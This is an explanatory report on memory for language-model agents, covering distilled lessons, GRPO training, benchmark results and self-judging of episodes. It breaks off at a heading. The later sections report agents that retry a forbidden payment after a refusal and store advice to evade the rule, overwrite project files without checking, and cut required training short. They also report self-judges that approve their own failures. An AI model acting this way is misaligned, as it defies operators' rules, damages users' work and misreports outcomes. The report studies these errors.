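# Language-model agents that learn from a memory of distilled experience: building it, using it and keeping it from overfitting

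## Agents, episodes and stored experience

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps. The model reads a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Coding and web-browsing assistants work this way. Without a memory of earlier tasks, an agent will probably repeat its mistakes, because the model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, do not change between tasks and nothing carries over from earlier transcripts.

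Since about 2023, researchers have tried to fix this by giving agents a memory, a store outside the weights that the agent writes to after one task and reads from during later ones. Many systems fill the store with short pieces of advice that a model distills from records of earlier attempts. Some also train the agent by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) while it reads that advice.

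The combination can overfit in two ways. A model that always had advice during training may perform well only when it has advice. Advice drawn from a few tasks may also be true only of those tasks. Training scores can keep rising despite either problem.

### One episode in a simulated kitchen

Much of the research uses *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game about housework. The game describes a room in words, sets a goal such as "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin", and accepts typed commands such as "go to countertop 1". It returns a line of text after each command. If the command fails, that line is "Nothing happens", with no reason given.

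The following episode is a made-up example in the style of that game, and it leaves out the search through drawers and cabinets. The goal is "put a clean tomato in diningtable", and the opening description lists two countertops, a fridge, a sink basin and a dining table.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 2 | On the countertop 2, you see a knife 1, a plate 1, and a tomato 1. |
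| 2 | take tomato 1 from countertop 2 | You pick up the tomato 1 from the countertop 2. |
| 3 | clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 4 | clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 5 | go to sinkbasin 1 | On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing. |
| 6 | clean tomato 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the tomato 1 using the sinkbasin 1. |
| 7 | go to diningtable 1 | On the diningtable 1, you see a bowl 1. |
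| 8 | put tomato 1 in/on diningtable 1 | You won! |

One complete attempt like this is an *episode*. The full record of it, with observations, actions, the outcome and any reasoning the model wrote between actions, is a *trajectory*. The outcome here is a reward of 1, and an attempt that ran out of steps would earn 0. (Shridhar and colleagues stopped their own agent at 50 steps.)

The *prompt* is all the text the model reads before it chooses an action, including the goal, the latest observation, recent turns, and whatever else the designer adds. The *policy* is the model's way of choosing, which depends on both the weights and the prompt. It gives probabilities for actions, so eight attempts in the same kitchen can produce eight different trajectories. The word "agent" has also been used more loosely. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some researchers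 in 2023 and 2024 applied it to any model that could call a calculator.

The blunder at steps 3 and 4 is a real one. *ReAct* (2022) prints an ALFWorld episode in which a model picks up a knife, issues the cleaning command without having walked to the sink, reads "Nothing happens", and repeats the same command until it is hopelessly stuck. The tomato episode gets out of the trap, and that makes it worth learning from. A model asked to distil it might write this entry (also constructed), laid out in the three fields that Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRL*, use for theirs:

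- **Name:** Stand at the sink before cleaning.
- **Principle:** Go to the sink basin first, then give the clean command. If the result is "Nothing happens", check where you are before repeating it.
- **When to apply:** The goal asks for a clean object.

The same trajectory also supports the entry "Tomatoes are on countertop 2." That entry is accurate and would have saved time in this kitchen, but it is nearly useless in ALFWorld's test games. One test set moves the objects around within familiar rooms, and the other uses rooms the agent has never entered. The sink entry still applies in both because it describes how the game works.

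Even the sink entry could be more general. An entry about going to an object before using it would also cover heating and cooling tasks, which use the microwave and the fridge. Some designers have written this rule into the prompt by hand, as in the ALFWorld set-up of *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), where storing it in memory would add nothing. That set-up also replaces the "put" command with "move", so an entry that repeated step 8 word for word would be wrong there.

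### Where experience can go

A finished trajectory can influence later behaviour by three routes.

An agent's past experience can go into the prompt. The system stores the trajectory, or something distilled from it, and adds the relevant part to the prompt on a later task. In this report, "memory" means this stored material, not the agent's running record of the current episode, which is also in the prompt but disappears when the episode ends. Xia and colleagues retrieve entries before the episode starts, while *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent search the memory at any point as one of its actions. The *EvolveR* agent answers factual questions, and one of its entries reads "For comparison questions, gather data on both items before concluding". An entry takes effect as soon as it is in the prompt, a person can read it, and deleting it removes its effect. However, it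 takes up space in every prompt that includes it, and the model may ignore it.

A trajectory can also go into the training batch, the set of examples used for the next weight update. Reinforcement learning for language models usually trains on fresh attempts by the current policy and then discards them. Experience replay keeps old attempts and trains on them again. ALFWorld's original agent used replay, with a buffer that could hold 500,000 episodes, and newer replay methods for language-model agents are direct alternatives to memory.

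The third destination is the weights. Training stores experience there in a form that nobody can read or delete line by line, but that takes up no prompt space and needs no retrieval. *Internalization* means moving the content of an entry into the weights so that the agent no longer needs the entry. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counts the program around the model as a place where know-how can persist, for instance as a rule that forces a check before the agent submits its work.

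Four early systems worked only through the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. *Reflexion* (2023) had an agent write a short reflection after a failed attempt and then retry the same task, and over 12 rounds it solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games. Because each retry returned the agent to the same kitchen, a lesson as specific as "tomatoes are on countertop 2" would have helped. *ExpeL* (2023) took the harder step of extracting insights across different training tasks for use on new ones, and it also recalled similar successful trajectories at test time. Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent, stored its skills as runnable code. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) abstracted trajectories into reusable workflows, according to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026). In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) see a general drift from keeping raw records,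 to correcting them one at a time, to drawing rules from many at once.

### The objective, without a memory and with one

Reinforcement learning needs a quantity to maximize. For an agent without a memory it is the average reward over tasks and attempts, which Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *G-Skill*, write as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau)\,]$$

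Here $x$ is a task from the collection $D$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\tau$ is the trajectory the policy produces on that task, and $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over". If the reward is always 0 or 1, $J$ is the success rate.

With a memory there is one more step. A retrieval rule $R$ draws an entry $m$ (or a few entries) from the store $M$, and the policy acts given both the task and the entry:

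$$J_M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ m \sim R(\cdot \mid x, M),\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m)}\,[\,r(\tau)\,]$$

In practice, entries are rarely drawn at random. Xia and colleagues always include a set of general entries and add up to six that resemble the task description. Hou and colleagues supply at most one entry about the whole task and two about the current step. When the agent searches the memory itself, as in EvolveR, it receives the entry partway through the trajectory, but the average is still taken over what the agent does with it.

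The reward is the same in both formulas, but $J_M$ depends on the store as well as the weights, so a system can raise $J_M$ by improving either.

Both kinds of overfitting are visible in the second formula. Suppose that, after training on cleaning tasks, policy A always walks to the sink before cleaning, while policy B does so only when the sink entry is in its prompt. If retrieval never fails, both earn the same $J_M$, so training does not favor A. Their returns differ under $J$, where the memory is empty and B no longer walks to the sink first. Running a trained agent with an empty memory is called the *memory-off test*.

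The other problem lies in $D$. During training, the average is over a finite set of games, and the store's entries come from those same games. If a kitchen repeats, the entry "tomatoes are on countertop 2" is correct again and raises the training score, even though it doesn't apply to other kitchens. Hou and colleagues guard against the simplest case by not retrieving entries whose task description is identical to the current one, but entries from nearly identical tasks can still be retrieved.

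### How GRPO turns eight attempts into a lesson for the weights

Most of the agents discussed here train with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt should go, and then rewards attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO replaces the second network by running the model several times on the same task and comparing the attempts with one another.

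For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, attempt $i$ receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes the actions in attempts with positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. Two brakes keep the update small. A clip limits how much credit a single update can claim for changing an action's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model.

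DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question. Agent papers commonly use eight, presumably because an episode of a household task takes far more resources to run than an attempt at a math question.

Suppose that six of eight attempts at the tomato task succeed. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, about +0.58, and each failure gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, about −1.73. The total upward push from the six successes equals the total downward push from the two failures. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1 and the group's success rate is $p$, successes get √((1 − p)/p) and failures get −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight.

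| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

(Code that divides by $G - 1$ when it computes the standard deviation, the form from which *SPPO* (2026) starts, gives +0.54 and −1.62 for the six-of-eight case. Nothing important turns on this.)

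The top and bottom rows matter most. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights get no signal from that task. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training curves do not reveal this, since loss and accuracy can look stable while such groups contribute nothing. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no signal, but there the policy has little left to learn. The all-fail group is the bigger problem because it marks the tasks just beyond the agent's ability. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that under plain GRPO, the agent improves on these tasks only indirectly, when training on somewhat easier tasks happens to improve the shared weights.

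Failed attempts can still contain useful information, though. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group of eight on a programming problem. Four attempts used up their text allowance without running any code, a fifth hit the limit after a single failed run, and the other three ran code up to the turn limit and settled on a wrong algorithm. A reader could draw two useful pieces of advice from these attempts, but GRPO learns nothing from them. This is probably the best argument for combining reinforcement learning with a memory. A lesson distilled from failures, or taken from a related task, may turn zero successes in eight into one, which is enough to produce a large update to the weights.

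Memory complicates this comparison. Xia and colleagues retrieve the entries first and then run all eight attempts with the same ones in the prompt. If a good entry lifts the group from two successes to six, the mean rises too, and the advantages still add up to zero. The advantages therefore show which attempts used an entry well but not whether the entry helped. Training also raises an action's probability *given a prompt that contains the entry*, so any improvement without the entry is a side effect.

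A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as observations and search results, and training should not credit the policy for it. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to use a search engine, excluded retrieved text from the training loss. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way with PPO answered 48.0% of one question set correctly, compared with 38.8% when retrieved text was included in the loss.

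### The benchmarks and what their scores measure

**ALFWorld** has six types of household task: placing one object, placing two, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. It has 3,553 training games, 140 test games in familiar rooms and 134 test games in unfamiliar rooms.

**WebShop** (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. An agent searches, clicks and buys, and its reward is the share of requested attributes, options and price limits that the purchase meets, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. Success means a reward of exactly 1. A purchase of the right type that meets three of four conditions counts as 0.75 in the average score but as a failure in the success rate. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. Recent work often uses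 a much smaller store. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 products, so its results are not comparable with the human figure.

**The search question-answering sets** are seven collections of factual questions that the agent answers using a search engine. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique and Bamboogle need several facts combined. Search-R1 trains only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference exactly, and tests whether the skill carries over to the other five sets. Later papers copied this setup.

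Most published comparisons use small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives success rates in percent for one of them, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last row comes from *Skill-V* (2026) and the others from Xia and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier work.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no memory | 14.8 | 7.8 |
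| Reflexion | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| ExpeL | 46.3 | 11.2 |
| GRPO without a memory | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SkillRL (GRPO with a memory) | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| Skill-V (training with a memory) | 95.3 | 85.9 |

For a model this small, training the weights helped far more than putting advice in the prompt, and training with advice did better still. The evidence for that further gain is weaker than the table suggests. When Hou and colleagues reran SkillRL on ALFWorld with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 66.1%, compared with 76.9% for GRPO alone. With a different model of four billion parameters, SkillRL reached 61.3% and GRPO alone 38.7%. Neither result is conclusive, because Hou and colleagues were testing a rival method and each figure comes from a single training run. But a memory evidently does not help every model on every budget.

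Their test games were also the 140 in familiar rooms, and every memory-based agent could read its store during the test but not change it. Such scores estimate $J_M$ in kitchens the agent already knows, but they don't measure how well policy B would do without its sink entry.

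## What to store: whole episodes, lessons or procedures

After the tomato episode, a system can store the whole trajectory or something shorter made from it. A designer can turn a stored trajectory into a lesson later, but cannot rebuild the trajectory from the lesson.

### Five forms of the tomato episode

The sizes below are rough estimates in tokens, the units of text that a model reads (a short word, or part of a longer one).

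| Form | What the memory would hold | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | All eight commands and the game's replies | 200 |
| Summary | "Took a tomato from countertop 2, failed twice to clean it there, cleaned it at the sink, put it on the dining table." | 30 |
| Workflow | "Take the object. Go to the sink. Clean the object. Go to the target. Put the object there." | 25 |
| Lesson | The sink entry, with its name, principle and "when to apply" line | 60 |
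| Code | A function that takes an object, a source and a target, and issues the six necessary commands | 100 |

Real episodes are much longer, since agents search, reason and make more mistakes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues put ten ALFWorld trajectories in each prompt, which took about 15,400 tokens. Web pages take up even more space. One raw page typically takes thousands of tokens, while a summary of the step takes dozens (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, *M2*, 2026).

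**A full trajectory** keeps the exact commands, their order and the failures. Writing it needs no extra model call, whereas a reflection needs one call per trajectory and extracting separate facts can need one per step, according to *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026). However, it takes up a lot of prompt space when the agent uses it later. A store of raw episodes also grows with every task and can leak private content, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). Full trajectories work best when the next task is of the same type and uses the same commands.

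**A summary** records what happened and, if the writer is careful, why the attempt succeeded or failed. It loses the exact commands but often keeps useless details such as "countertop 2". It suits retries of the same task, which is what Reflexion used its reflections for.

**A workflow** keeps the order of the steps and leaves out the mistakes. The ALFWorld prompt in *MemRL* (2026) specifies a script of three to five high-level steps. Such a script is quick to read, but it doesn't help an agent that follows it and sees "Nothing happens". A weak model may need more than an outline. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model used entries drawn from a stronger model's trajectories on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. Adding worked examples of subtasks to the workflows raised its score by 25 points.

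**A lesson** keeps a reason and, ideally, the conditions under which it holds. It drops the names, places and exact commands, so it fits tasks that differ from the source. It can still be long. *ElasticMem* (2026) specifies 150 to 250 words per household skill, which is more than the whole tomato trajectory.

**Code** stores the procedure in a form the agent can run. One function call replaces six decisions by the model, and only the function's name and description need to be in the prompt. A programmer can also test the function. On web tasks in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), agents with executable skills had an 11.3% higher success rate than agents with written workflows. Checking new skills by running them accounted for 4.2 points on the shopping site.

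Code is rigid, though. The tomato function fails if the tomato is in a closed fridge or if the game renames "put" to "move", while an agent reading advice can adjust. *Metis* (2026) built text and code memories from the same AppWorld experience. Accuracy was lower on tasks the agent had not yet stored anything about than on tasks the memory came from, by 22.3 points with code and 5.6 points with text. Building the code memory also took about a million more tokens. Metis therefore turns a written plan into code only after the agent has selected it for several tasks. With this policy, the agent solved 66.7% of the development tasks, compared with 63.2% when the system wrote code after every task and 62.3% with text alone.

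When a stored function fits the new problem exactly, reusing it mostly saves tokens. On 71 such programming problems in *FlowEvo* (2026), reusing code solved 85.9% with 204 tokens per problem, and using written workflows solved 87.3% with 378 tokens. The difference in accuracy is one problem.

The form of a memory entry matters even when the underlying experience is the same. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents working on command-line and software tasks the same past attempts, either as a tidied workflow or as a distilled skill (a page of steps, preconditions and known failures). Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the workflow and 59.1% with neither. Only the 6-point gap between skill and workflow is statistically reliable, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 11 points.

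Agents also ran out of time more often with workflows (10.6% of runs) than with skills (4.4%), probably because the workflows kept unnecessary steps from earlier attempts. They misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the skill runs and 0.4% of the workflow runs. The skill runs also used more tokens in total, so a shorter entry doesn't guarantee that an episode will use fewer tokens. All these figures come from agents retrying the same tasks that had supplied the entries, so they are weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

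### Carrying memories between kinds of coding task

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent can benefit from attempts at much less similar tasks, such as whether attempts at contest problems help it fix a bug in a large project.

Kim and colleagues used six benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (contest problems), Aider Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), ReplicationBench (reproducing astrophysics papers) and MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research). They took at most 100 tasks from each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted every task, judged whether each attempt had succeeded and wrote the memories, with different instructions for successes and failures. Before testing on a benchmark, they removed every memory that came from it. For each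 task, they then put the three most similar remaining memories in the prompt at the start.

Each memory took one of four forms. *Trajectories* held the commands and their outputs without the model's reasoning. *Workflows* held a goal and the commands used to achieve it. *Summaries* described the task, what happened and why. *Insights* had a title, a description and general advice, and the writer was instructed not to mention specific files.

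| Memory in the prompt | Solved in at least one of three attempts (%) | Average success per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Trajectories | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 45.4 |

More abstract forms transferred better, but the differences were small. The published rates are consistent with the agent solving 257 of 491 tasks without memory, 262 with trajectories and 275 with insights. Per attempt, insights beat summaries by only 0.3 percentage points. Effects also varied by benchmark. Insights raised the ReplicationBench score from 11.1% to 18.9% but left Aider Polyglot at 47.0%, and trajectories lowered Terminal-Bench 2 from 31.5% to 27.0%. Insights also helped two larger open models, by 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder. Kim and colleagues compared all four forms only on GPT-5-mini.

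Insights differ from trajectories in length and layout as well as abstraction, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with each other. They had a model guess the original task from each insight and treated insights that revealed the task as specific. On three benchmarks, the least specific 30% of insights led to 53.4% success and the most specific 30% to 52.3%. This also favors abstraction, but by only 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues also prove that transfer improves with abstraction, but the proof assumes that task-specific content is only noise for a new task, which is most of what it is meant to show.

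Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify how memory had helped on the tasks that the agent solved only with insights. Most of the help was advice on working habits, such as inspecting files before editing, testing after each change and following the required output format. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5%. In one case, the agent used an insight from a contest problem, to write a quick self-contained test, and fixed a bug in the web framework Django that it had failed to fix without memory.

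Success also rose as the pool of memories grew and covered more kinds of task. On three benchmarks, the success rate was 63.0% with 431 insights from other domains, 60.1% with ReasoningBank (an earlier system limited to memories from the same benchmark), and 58.4% without memory. Memories written by a different model also helped, though less than the agent's own.

The agent also failed some tasks with memory that it had solved without it. This is *negative transfer*, a loss caused by applying experience from one task to another. Kim and colleagues found three kinds.

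- **Misleading surface similarity.** A memory resembles the task in wording but not in structure. The goal "put a cool tomato in diningtable" closely matches an entry about cleaning a tomato, and an agent that follows the entry walks to the sink when it needs the fridge.
- **False confidence from checks.** A memory recommends a check, and the agent treats passing it as proof of success. It might confirm that a tomato is on the table and forget that the goal asked for a clean one.
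- **Good practice applied where it doesn't belong.** An agent might wash every object it picks up, including those that it only has to move.

Two of their cases show how ordinary these errors look. In a C++ exercise, the agent retrieved a workflow for writing an R program into a single new file, copied the pattern and overwrote the project's C++ files without checking their structure. In a machine-learning task, it retrieved advice to check that data and model files exist before starting a compute-intensive run, and used it to justify a short trial run when the task required full training.

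Kim and colleagues blame poor retrieval and poor adaptation for all three kinds. But plain similarity search gave larger gains than having a model re-rank the memories or rewrite them for the task.

### The case for keeping whole episodes

Kim and colleagues tested memories on unfamiliar kinds of task. But when the new task resembles an earlier one, raw trajectories often do better than any shorter form of memory.

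Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, stored successful ALFWorld trajectories, short scripts that a model wrote from them, or both. On the test games, GPT-4o succeeded 42.1% of the time without memory, 56.4% with scripts, 74.3% with trajectories and 77.9% with both. The four conditions ranked the same way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fang and colleagues suggest that scripts generalize better to the test games, but trajectories did better there with all three models.

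Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found a similar pattern with newer models. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini went from 54% without memory to 90% with all the stored trajectories in its prompt. Three published systems that distil trajectories into advice reached between 58% and 85%. The results were less clear-cut on AppWorld, where, with Claude Haiku 4.5, one distilling system reached 74% and the best set of trajectories reached 70%. Zhang and colleagues also put every stored entry in the prompt, which would be impractical for an agent with thousands of episodes.

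Storing raw records also avoids the errors a model can introduce when it writes a lesson. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of writing lessons on a stream of visual puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with raw trajectories, 70.0% when it wrote lessons once, without seeing or changing earlier ones, and 43.2% when it kept rewriting its lessons in place. Most of the loss therefore came from repeated rewriting.

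The detail that makes a trajectory valuable can also make it harmful. Li and colleagues reused Fang and colleagues' ALFWorld trajectories in a set-up with slightly different command wording. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.4% without retrieved memory and 20.1% with the full trajectories. After a program corrected 19 of the 877 lines to the current wording, the model scored 82.1%. With newly collected trajectories, which already had the right wording, it scored 79.9%. Agents copy commands closely, so outdated ones do harm even when the rest of the episode still applies.

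### How a lesson loses its conditions and its certainty

A model might shorten the sink entry to "Visit the sink before putting an object down." This advice is right for cleaning tasks but wrong for heating, cooling and plain placing, and the wording doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of interference in ALFWorld between plain placing tasks and tasks that involve cleaning first. The more lessons the model distilled from one type, the more they misled the agent on the other.

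Repeated rewriting can gradually remove the conditions attached to a memory. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld memory about a desk lamp that began as a concrete operation and was then confirmed on different kinds of object. The final version no longer listed those kinds, so someone reading only that version cannot tell which objects the evidence covers.

Distillation can also hide how uncertain a lesson is, which is easier to overlook. The tomato episode fits the rule "stand at the sink", but it also fits "cleaning works on the third try". A person reading the trajectory can see that both rules are possible and that only one episode supports either of them. The distilled entry contains only one rule, stated as fact.

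*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each. When its designers reduced these to definite statements, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. They had built the whole system around probabilities, so an ordinary memory would probably gain less from them. A simpler precaution is to tell the agent how far to trust an entry. Yan and colleagues present their insights as suggestions that the agent must verify against the current page before acting.

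Abstraction can also remove details that were wrong. In one science task from *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the agent had to find a living thing and put it in a red box in the kitchen. With three overly specific memory entries, it searched a freezer in the workshop and failed. With a more general entry, it went to the greenhouse and found a cherry tree. *Auto-Dreamer* also reports a failure in which abstraction discarded details the agent needed. Luo and colleagues note that keeping the source cases beside a lesson lets a later reader inspect the lesson's assumptions when the task changes.

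### A rule for choosing

A reasonable default is to store the full trajectories and give the agent a short version that states when it applies and how many episodes support it. A full trajectory is worth adding to the prompt when it comes from the same type of task, the commands haven't changed and there is room for it. A procedure is worth writing as code once it has recurred across several different tasks.

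Some systems already work roughly this way. The agent in *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), which writes low-level programs for AI chips, waits until an experience has proved useful on several operations, then turns it into a short rule. The system keeps the source experience for reference but doesn't retrieve it while the rule is in use. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) stores trajectories, writes guidance for the current task and deletes the guidance afterwards.

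There is a strong case for storing trajectories, because a designer can use them to correct or replace a bad lesson. The main reason not to keep them is privacy.

The evidence for sending a short form is good in ALFWorld and weaker elsewhere. After Li and colleagues corrected the command wording, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 82.1% of the time with full trajectories, which took about 15,300 tokens. It succeeded 81.3% of the time with a trimmed version of about 1,600 tokens, and 79.1% with a bare list of commands of 290 tokens. A 72-billion-parameter model did slightly better with both short forms than with the full trajectories. A program cut these short forms from the record, so they avoid the errors that a model can introduce when it writes a lesson. But on a travel-planning benchmark, where early choices constrain later ones, the larger model succeeded 11.3% of the time with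 full trajectories and 6.4% with the short form.

The advice to prefer general lessons for unfamiliar tasks is the least certain of these recommendations. It depends heavily on Kim and colleagues' comparison, in which insights beat trajectories by 13 tasks out of 491 with one model. The advice to allow a full trajectory when the tasks match is based mainly on Fang and colleagues' result that scripts and trajectories together did best. All of these comparisons kept the model's weights fixed, and a policy that trains while reading its memory may respond differently to each form.

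## How an episode is judged and turned into a memory entry

To turn a finished episode into a stored lesson, a system usually collects one or more attempts at a task, decides which succeeded, extracts a lesson, states when the lesson applies, and saves it. A language model usually carries out the middle three steps and can make mistakes in each.

Judging an episode is easy in ALFWorld because the game prints "You won!" when the agent succeeds. Outside benchmarks, the judge often has to decide whether an episode succeeded without knowing the right answer. A shopping site, for example, doesn't show whether an agent answered a customer's question correctly.

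### ReasoningBank, from the attempt to the entry

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for an agent that receives tasks one after another and never sees a correct answer. The memory starts empty.

The agent attempts a task with the entries from the most similar earlier task in its prompt. The same model then reads the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and judges the episode a "success" or "failure". Its instructions list what to check. For example, if the user wanted a shop's most-searched items, the agent should have sorted the list by number of searches, so an episode without that action has probably failed.

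If the attempt is judged a success, the model is instructed to explain why it worked and turn the reason into a strategy. If it is judged a failure, the model is instructed to find the cause and write down how to prevent it. In both cases the model may write at most three entries, and the advice should not depend on a particular website or request.

Each entry has a *title* that names the strategy, a one-sentence *description*, and the *content*, which holds the advice and the reasoning behind it. No field records when the entry applies, so the writer has to state this in the text. The system saves the entries along with the request and the full trajectory, and never merges, rewrites or deletes anything. Ouyang and colleagues kept storage simple so that any gain would come from the entries themselves.

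One test task asks for the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest order. With a memory entry from an earlier task in its prompt, it went through the full order history and found the right date.

The main test was WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites including a shop, its administration pages, a code-hosting site and a forum. The table gives success rates on 684 tasks, in percent. Synapse stores whole trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory stores workflows from successful attempts. The last row adds a comparison of five attempts per task.

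| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Synapse | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank, comparing five attempts | 51.8 | 56.3 | 48.8 |

All the memory systems in this test used the same retrieval and storage and differed only in what they wrote, so the test is fairly good evidence about the writing step. It is weaker evidence about whether entries transfer between websites, because only 29 of the tasks involve more than one site. On those tasks, ReasoningBank (with one attempt per task) solved only one or two more than the agent without memory, depending on the model.

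With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 38.8% of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 34.2% without memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.0% to 57.4%. The gains were small in absolute terms on Mind2Web, which replays recorded web tasks and counts a task as solved only if the agent gets every step right. On its cross-task test, Flash went from 3.3% to 4.8%.

With Flash, judging episodes and extracting memory entries took about 3,700 tokens per task. The episodes also became shorter, so the total rose only from about 50,800 to 53,100 tokens per task.

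### When the judge is wrong

Ouyang and colleagues checked the judge on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, where the benchmark supplies the true outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of its own episodes correctly, so more than a quarter went to the writer with the wrong instructions.

*ReasoningBank* also simulated better and worse judges by randomly flipping a chosen share of the true outcomes. The agent's success rate was about the same with any judge between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with a perfect one. In their summary for Google's research site, Yan and Lee (2026) conclude that the self-judgement does not need to be perfectly accurate.

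The errors matter more for a weak agent, because it has more failures to mislabel. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, solved 17.1% of the shopping tasks without memory. If it judged as accurately as Flash, with the same error rate on successes and failures, then in 100 episodes it would correctly pass about 12 of its 17 successes and wrongly pass about 23 of its 83 failures. Roughly two thirds of the "successes" it learned from would be failures. ReasoningBank still raised Gemma's success rate to 24.1%, perhaps because much of the advice is sensible whichever set of instructions the writer gets. A model that has seen an agent get too many search results can recommend a narrower search even if it believes the attempt succeeded.

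Randomly flipping the judge's verdicts is probably too easy a test, though. In ReasoningBank the judge and the agent are the same model, so the judge is likely to miss errors that the agent didn't notice while acting. A model that mistakes "Recent Orders" for the whole order history may well approve its own wrong answer every time.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error and calls it the *Self-Confirmation Trap*, in which the agent makes a mistake, endorses it when reflecting on the episode, and stores it as advice. In the paper's example, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries anyway, is refused, decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

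One experiment measured the harm on retail customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, using cases in which the agent had retrieved a lesson of this kind. The agent ran 60 times with the bad lesson, 60 times without it, and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Lesson in the prompt | Agent repeated the error (%) | Agent completed the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, wrong | 50 | 40 |
| Removed | 30 | 55 |
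| Corrected | 20 | 65 |

These results are compatible with ReasoningBank's tolerance of a bad judge. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over every task, including the many in which a bad entry never reached the prompt, while Zhu and colleagues looked only at cases where one did. A noisy judge can therefore do little harm on average even though a wrong entry does real damage on the tasks that retrieve it.

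### Why successes alone credit the wrong steps

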